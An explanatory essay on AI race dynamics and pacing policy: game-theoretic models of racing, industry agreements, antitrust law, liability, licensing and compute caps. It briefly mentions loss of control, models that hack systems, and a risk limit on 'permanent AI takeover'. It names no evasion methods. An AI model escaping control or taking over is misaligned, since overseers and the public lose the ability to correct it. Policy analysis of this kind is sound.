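Most of the case for a race assumes that China is trying to build AGI, or even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), before the United States does. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China, disputes this. It argues that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that its leaders had not made it a national priority. They wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a huge state project, and concluded that the real race to AGI was between American companies, with China as the excuse.

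Transformer adds that AI+, China's main national AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. However, the article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for his view. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is.

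Many people in American politics take the race for granted. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In September 2026 President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a more careful case. He proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, achieve "robust military superiority," and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing with it. This argument requires only that China could get there first and that the result would be terrible, not that China is racing now. Evidence about Beijing's current plans can't refute it, but does affect how urgent it is. Amodei does not think the danger from China rules out regulation at home. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects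 that some government rules binding everyone will be necessary, but wants them to be as light as possible.

Low Chinese spending is also hard to interpret, because a country short of chips would concentrate on practical applications whether or not its leaders wanted superintelligence. An AI governance expert in Beijing told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs with fewer chips and less capital. More chips could make that bet more sensible. If China imported H200s in large numbers, the government's choice between gathering them into a few enormous training sites and spreading them among ordinary businesses would help show whether its leaders want superintelligence.

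China has also shown some signs of interest in AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it, and the Chinese government promised in its five-year plan of March 2026 to "explore development paths" toward it. The public evidence for a race among companies in both countries is stronger than the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence.

Even a real race might not have a permanent winner. A Lowy Institute article argues that if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, as other countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons.

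### If winning really would be decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. The assumptions, which they accept, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

Under those assumptions, a state that saw its rival close to success would have good reason to attack the rival's data centers. A system powerful enough to defeat China's military could also threaten the United States if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, a few officials or executives would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

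Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

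The 11% depends heavily on the invented scores. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back. A government that trusts its own engineers and expects to use its power well might score racing alone closer to 9.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational state could end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers equally bad. The United States will then build. But if inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, it would be safer holding back, even though its own technology had not changed.

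### The "suicide region"

The economist David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in a model first posted in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states that are each able to launch AGI. Launching costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe, and the state that launched it wins the whole prize, *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*, no matter who launched. The expected results are:

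- For the state that launches: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- For the other state: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected harm from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Launching first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that *I* is 8, *π* is 80%, *D* is 100 and *V* is 20. The state that launches can expect 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, while the other can expect −20. Each state therefore expects to lose by launching, but to lose more if the other launches first. If *I*, *π* and *D* stay the same, states will rush into a launch that they expect to leave them worse off whenever the prize, *V*, is between 10 and 35. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

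If *D* were 1,000, the range would extend from 10 to 260. In this version of the model, a worse catastrophe means that more of the launches that would happen anyway are bad bets, but it doesn't make anybody launch sooner.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive. The loss from catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and with the same numbers a state would strike first only for a prize above 35. The difference comes from Tan's assumption that if one state doesn't launch AGI, the other will. If both could wait and get 0, neither would choose −12. Tan defends the assumption by describing a race already underway, with a rival already speeding up. Tan and *The Manhattan Trap* therefore disagree mainly about whether a state can still believe that its rival will wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,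 2026) takes the more hopeful side and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, that there are only two states, and that the AI is equally likely to be safe whoever launches it. Tan relaxes the last assumption. If a state thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects a payoff of −30 from letting the rival launch. Launching its own AI would give it −28 even if the prize were worth nothing. Both states can believe this about each other at once, and in that case a larger catastrophe does make them more eager to launch.

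Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise states' estimates of *D*. But it could also lower their estimates of *π*, the chance that a launch is safe. If both states came to think that chance was 40% instead of 80%, they would wait until the prize reached 20 rather than 10. A limited disaster could therefore delay a launch even in Tan's model, if states concluded from it that their AI was harder to control than they had thought.

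### Three questions for any lever

These models suggest three questions to ask about any measure meant to slow a race:

- Does it bind every racer? If so, nobody falls behind by obeying.
- Does it change the prize? In Tan's example, guaranteeing the loser 42% of the prize would raise the launch point from 10 to 60, where the two states together would break even.
- Does it change what rivals can see? A state that can see its rival holding back has less reason to assume the worst. But Tan expects that a state which sees its rival about to launch may rush to launch first.

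| Lever | Binds every racer? | Changes the prize? | Changes what rivals can see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company agreements | Only companies that join and stay | Slightly, if members share what they learn | Yes, if members accept inspections |
| Liability | Companies within reach of the courts, but not states | Yes, by making a reckless win less profitable | Somewhat, when lawsuits reveal documents |
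| Licensing | Companies that need the license, but not foreign states | Little, since the first company licensed still gains a lead | The regulator sees more, but rivals may not |
| Export controls | No, they restrict only some foreign buyers | Little, though they make it harder for those buyers to win | Little, and smuggling or foreign rentals may hide more |
| National compute cap | Every developer in the country | Yes, if it limits how far a leader can pull ahead | Yes, if developers must report their compute |
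| Treaty | States that join, and companies through their laws | Yes, if members share the benefits | Yes, if it includes inspections |

Liability, licensing and a national compute cap can influence the race between companies, but in the United States opponents can object that each would let China get ahead. Export controls partly answer that objection without slowing American companies. If the United States combined them with a national cap, the controls could preserve the American lead while the cap made companies use some of it to work on safety. Chinese leaders might still see the combination as a plan to keep China behind. The United States would have a better chance of persuading them otherwise if it offered to relax the controls in return for a cap that bound both countries.

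## Can AI companies agree among themselves to slow down?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), starts from this exchange.

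Courts enforce most agreements between companies, but they might refuse to enforce one between OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, because it could break competition law. Each company would then keep the agreement only if it expected to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

### Keeping an agreement without a court

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gets 3 if both are cautious, 4 if it alone speeds up, and 2 if both speed up. Suppose the companies face this choice every month, and each plans to speed up for good once it catches the other cheating. Compared with staying cautious, a cheat gains 1 a month until its rival notices, then loses 1 a month for as long as the race lasts. If the rival notices after one month, the cheat gains overall only if the race ends in less than two months. If the rival takes six months to notice, the cheat gains overall if the race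 ends in less than a year.

The agreement therefore depends on how long the companies expect to keep competing and how quickly they can detect cheating. Each company must also believe that the other would respond to cheating by speeding up. That threat is credible in this example because a company whose rival has cheated gets 2 by speeding up and 0 by staying cautious. It would be less credible if speeding up made a catastrophe much more likely, since a catastrophe would also hurt the company carrying out the threat.

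An AI race may also end, because if AI takes over AI research, the first company to reach that point might gain too large a lead for rivals to punish it for breaking an agreement. If two companies both knew when that would happen, neither would have a reason to hold back in the last month. Each would then expect the other to cheat in that month, which would remove the reason to hold back in the month before, and so on back to the start of the agreement.

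Speeding up permanently is also a risky response when measurements are poor, because a company that mistook a rival's more efficient training for cheating would start a race that neither wanted. Speeding up for a month or two would punish cheating less severely, but the agreement could survive a mistake.

### When pacing pays

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government involvement. In their model, each company can advance at any speed from zero (a pause) to one (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between these two, and at any moment it can keep models safe up to a certain level of capability. If either company exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

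Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 20%, and safety research moves at half that speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 10% and there is no danger. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points to each company's yearly growth, which isn't worth the danger if the yearly hazard is above 10%.

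A leader that slows to half speed alone gives up half of its own 40%. If its rival always races, it will slow down only if the hazard is above 20%. So there are three possibilities:

| Yearly hazard from racing | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing |
| 10% to 20% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | Pacing |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows down while its rival catches up, and then both keep to a safe pace. But if the leader expects its rival to keep racing, slowing down would reduce its expected profit by about 1.5%, so it races too. In this range, the threat of a permanent race can also hold companies to an agreement, because each would rather race than slow down alone.

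Faster safety research makes it easier for AI companies to slow down, because they give up less speed by waiting for it. Companies that care more about future profits are also more willing to slow down.

"Fudenberg and Koh (2026)" can mean either *Racing to Ruin*, published in July, or *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses this citation for *Racing to Ruin*. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, a company that stops can never start again.

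### Models that rivals can't see

A company can test its rivals' products, but not models they haven't yet released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A company can use the lag to race while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. With a one-year lag and an agreed pace of half speed, the cheating company would be half a year of full-speed progress ahead when its rival found out. It would keep that lead even if the rival then raced.

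With the same invented numbers, and future profits discounted at 30% a year, their formula gives the longest lag that an agreement can survive:

| Yearly hazard from racing | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 38 months |
| 20% or more | Any |

The agreement can survive a longer lag when racing is more dangerous, because a company that cheats also risks its own future. It is most fragile when racing is only slightly worse than pacing, or when executives think the difference is small.

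Seeing sooner what rivals are doing usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh found an exception in their July model, in which each company suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. If the companies trust each other very little, they race until there is a disaster. If they trust each other moderately, speeding up detection can at first make things worse, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to stop first. If both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem, which is probably smaller in real life because a company that stopped first could start again.

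Both models have only two companies, which agree about how dangerous racing is. The models therefore leave out the possibility that a single company that thinks racing is less dangerous than the others do can restart a race. With three companies, speeding up to punish one that broke the agreement would also hurt the one that had kept it.

### Two early schemes

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious developer that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Keeping that promise would have ended a race rather than slowed it. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the leader would succeed within two years. But no other company made the same promise, and OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the leader was close enough and careful enough.

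In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed coordinated pausing. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, a shared auditor or a law.

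Under coordinated pausing, reporting a bad test result would put a developer at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to stop too. But a developer about to take the lead would still have a reason to test less rigorously, since a failed test would delay it. The scheme would therefore work better if someone other than the developer ran the tests.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

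*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from employees of frontier developers, asked for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, not for a slowdown. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, all of whom had some influence over their companies' speed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

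OpenAI's response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future." Less than two months later, Amodei argued that the time had come. Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
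- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators' job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

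Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag in their model. That works only if rivals soon learn what the evaluators find, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. For an agreement on speed, evaluators could instead publish a short monthly statement on whether the company had kept to the agreed pace. Rivals would then learn what they needed to know without learning how the company trains its models.

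Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon agreed publicly that the industry should slow down, but this did not commit any of them to a particular speed. OpenAI's leaders went further in November by proposing common limits.

The companies did sign something together on 29 September. President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president all put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

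1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

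The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law over time might make sense. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump, who called it morally binding, wants AI companies to police themselves.

The regular meetings would help sustain an agreement on speed if the companies had one. The audits would help less, because each company's auditors report to its own board rather than to its rivals. The companies also have not agreed how to respond to one that ignores the accord. A company could follow all four layers while developing AI as fast as it can.

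Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord may well prevent some accidents, particularly at companies that previously had no independent audits, but it does not change the reward for being first.

### What a six-week delay buys

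On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei, its CEO, wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

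Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers this a slight underestimate.

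Both could be right. Six weeks is a large part of a commercial lead, but Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their training methods during the delay, so the big run may produce a better model than it would have six weeks earlier.

The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic keeps it up. The group's median estimates depend on the length of the wait:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
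|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei has proposed making the longer period a legal requirement. These estimates come from a model of how AI might speed up AI research, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down to about 85, when it should stop the car. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to build its successors. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, but research would not stop for that long, because Anthropic's staff could keep using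 the previous model.

Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice. Anthropic will learn how much it loses by keeping its best model from its own researchers, and whether they find ways around the rule. Both would be useful to know before making every company wait 60 days.

A bigger weakness is that Anthropic is acting alone. In Gan's model, when only one of three developers holds back, risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that to try to lead a race to the top, Anthropic has to stay near the front, which encourages others to race to superintelligence. If OpenAI also delayed its next training run by six weeks, neither company would lose ground to the other, and embedded evaluators at both could confirm the delays. But the two companies might break the law by arranging this together.

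### Competition law

A company is generally free to slow down on its own for any reason. Competition law is much stricter about agreements between rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including price fixing and plain agreements to limit output. For others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to postpone new models could fall into either group, depending on its terms.

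AI companies that agree to slow down for safety might still break antitrust law. In 1978, in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because an industry that wants an exemption for such reasons has to ask Congress. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous could get the same answer.

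European law addresses the issue more directly, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" among its examples. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would also limit technical development, although it would hold back something dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that would have reduced harm.

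Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as they impose no unnecessary restrictions and do not eliminate competition. Companies could argue that safer AI is a form of progress, but this would be a considerable risk because the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, injured customers can sue for three times their losses, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison.

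The risk varies greatly with what the companies do:

| Action | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies warn each other about dangerous flaws | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Companies adopt common safety tests | Low, if the tests are open to everyone and don't shut out a competitor |
| Companies jointly ask for a law | Low in the United States, where courts protect joint lobbying |
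| Companies agree on launch dates, research spending or a pause | High |

To catch a rival cheating on an agreed pace, a company needs to know about the rival's training runs and launch dates, which is the kind of information cartels share. An independent evaluator could collect these plans from each company and report only whether the company had complied. That would make the exchange of information safer, but the slowdown itself could still be illegal.

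Trump's signature on the White House accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of an arrangement did not make it immune, because Congress had specified how companies could get immunity. The accord probably raises few antitrust problems, since it doesn't limit what the companies build or when.

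Congress could solve the antitrust problem by setting a limit itself, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace their AI development, with almost no further preparation.

Another option is a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on safety and speed. It could require a government official to attend the meetings, exclude any discussion of prices, customers or wages, and expire after a few years. The Defense Production Act is a partial precedent. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lawyers might dispute whether a law meant mainly to increase production can be used to slow it down.

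The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. This would be faster than passing a law, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

### Is pacing a cartel?

Others besides competition authorities have doubts. Karpf, who sees the AI race mainly as a contest for market share, questions whether the industry should set its own pace. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

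It is reasonable to suspect that AI executives who favor slowing down are motivated by profit. Suppose two companies are each about to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to take customers from each other. If they agree not to build it, their customers stay with the old models and each company saves $10 billion. Both would gain even if the new models were safe. An executive's support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real, though it could be real even if the executive also stood to profit.

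Companies can design an agreement so that it is less useful as a cartel. It could limit only the growth of capabilities at the frontier, so that companies still compete on price and service. It could also let smaller developers catch up. In the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower goes at full speed while the leader waits, so the leader loses its advantage. A rule that held every company to its current share of computing power would instead protect the leaders.

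Outsiders could also watch how the companies use the time and money they save. If prices rose while safety spending stayed flat, the agreement would look much more like a cartel. The safety explanation would be more convincing if the companies put those savings into security and alignment, as Anthropic says it is doing with its six weeks.

The objection that pacing is self-regulation is harder to answer, because the accord effectively is self-regulation. Embedded evaluators would be an improvement, especially if the company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding or decide what they publish. But evaluators can only report cheating. Someone else would have to limit the speed of development and act on the reports, and that should not be left to companies that profit from the result.

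Before a government takes on that role, companies can still agree on how to measure the pace of AI research and let outsiders check the measurements. The legal risk is fairly low because neither step requires them to coordinate their launches. A government would need both steps in place before it could enforce a limit on that pace.

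## Which national laws would change the incentive to race?

A law can weaken the incentive to race either by making a developer bear the danger its speed creates for others (the hazard externality) or by reducing what it gains from being first (the contest effect). A law that only requires more tests or paperwork may still prevent accidents, but it barely changes the incentive to race.

### Liability

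Liability law can make AI developers pay for harm they would otherwise impose on others. Suppose a company can launch a model a month early by skipping some tests, and the head start is worth $2 billion to it. Skipping the tests adds 3 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm, so it adds $3 billion of expected harm. The company will launch early if it never pays for accidents, but will wait if it must pay for all the harm.

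Suppose instead that the shortcut adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, more than three times as much as before. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only $1 billion. It therefore launches early, even though liability stopped it from taking the less dangerous shortcut.

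Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insured. American nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and also pay into a shared fund if any plant has a serious accident. A similar fund for AI would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but each would pay only part of the cost of any accident its own shortcuts caused.

Even a liability law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause would not remove the prize for coming first. In Gan's model, developers that take full account of the danger from their own research still compete for that prize, and the risk stays well above what it would be under a common rule.

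In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says a federal AI law should not weaken existing liability, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A race could lower that standard if courts judged each company by what its rivals do, but courts don't have to do so. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugboats had them. But lawsuits take years, and the leading companies are only months apart. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not sufficient.

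### Licensing and safety cases

A licensing law would forbid developers from releasing a model, or even training one, without official approval. The government could require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model won't cause serious harm.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something similar in June 2026, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would check models above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

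No developer falls behind by going through a review that its rivals also face. But if each review takes three months, a company that finishes its model a month before a rival still launches a month earlier. Whether rushing leads to an earlier launch depends on what happens to careless applications. Suppose that skipping tests lets a company apply a month sooner but raises its chance of rejection from 10% to 50%, and that a rejection delays the launch by four months. Skipping tests then saves one month but adds an average of 1.6 months of delay, so careful companies tend to launch first.

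A law that requires safety cases works only if reviewers can recognize a bad one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that they can, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on their own judgment under heavy pressure to approve, and they could favor one company over another. A rule that blocks only dangerous deployments also lets companies race until they have built a dangerous model, and thieves could steal their discoveries before any release.

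The cost of a review may also favor large companies. A $50 million safety case would equal about seven hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but six months of revenue for a start-up that takes in $100 million a year. Fewer competitors might race less, as they do in Gan's model, but the remaining companies would have more power over customers and perhaps over the regulator. Exempting developers far behind the frontier would reduce this problem, though not for a start-up about to catch up.

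### What current laws can do about speed

| Law | Documents and tests | What could delay a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, report before each release, incident reports | A promise in the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | The same, and possibly new state rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
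| EU AI Act, enforceable against providers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Model evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | A duty to reduce risks, and official orders to restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature says it aims for more transparency and leaves safety partly to developers "taking due care." A developer must publish a report before it offers a new frontier model to others, but no official has to approve the report.

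SB 53 could slow a developer whose framework promises a delay, because the developer has to comply with its own framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and a race gives it a motive to promise less. The maximum penalty for a violation, as given in Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, is only 0.05% of the head start's value in the liability example.

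New York came closer to regulating speed. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version dropped the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

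The act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could demand more detailed disclosures, but courts might not let it use a transparency law to limit the pace of AI development.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. If Anthropic earned $17 billion a quarter for a year, a 3% fine could reach about $2 billion, enough to cancel the value of the head start in the example. But the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers can argue about where that exemption ends. A company could also keep selling a withdrawn model outside Europe. Above all,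 the Commission would act against one provider at a time, so its rivals could continue without slowing down.

### Amodei's five principles

Federal legislation had largely stalled by November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House may resist. On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

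1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed organizations test and audit these models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could make this period substantially longer.
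5. Models that reach certain capability thresholds can't go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Assessments, audits and evaluators mostly provide information. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The power to block a model would partly answer this objection if officials were willing to use it against a leading company.

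The waiting period is the most direct attempt to limit speed. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, presents the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. This is plausible because a 60-day wait would disadvantage Anthropic much less if OpenAI and Google had to wait too. But investors did not react badly to the shorter wait. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

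Under a 60-day waiting period, a company that finishes a model a month ahead of its rival could still use it for research a month earlier, so the rule would slow the growth of the company's lead but not eliminate the lead. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two." Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their result doesn't independently confirm that group's similar estimates.

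### The AI Futures Project's domestic plan

The AI Futures Project would restrict what companies do with their compute. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the US government:

- A temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code the company publishes.
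- A ban on using models less than about nine months old for AI research.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors estimate for each company.

The publication requirement in the second option means regulators don't have to separate safety research from capability research, because a company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. A company could get around the customer requirement by having an outside firm generate training data and then buying that data, so the plan would forbid this.

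Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the best if the government does it well, because it would reward companies for reducing danger rather than for just slowing down. As an example, they give a limit of 1% a month on the risk of human extinction or a permanent AI takeover. They admit that this is far higher than the FAA's limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

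By November the group had a more detailed version of the second option. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips. Any job that made models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. An outside auditor would check the results. In the plan's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research and 19% serving customers. It could make up for some of the lost research by selling more of its compute to customers.

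In a longer web version, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says are not capability research. Companies could first include these disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them to financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research, including a waiting period, needs such checks.

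Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. But the cap limits the share of a company's compute that can go to capability research, so the permitted amount grows with the company's total. If a company's compute quadrupled in a year, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as the company in the example uses for capability research now. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to race for chips. A hard cap on the amount of compute would close this loophole.

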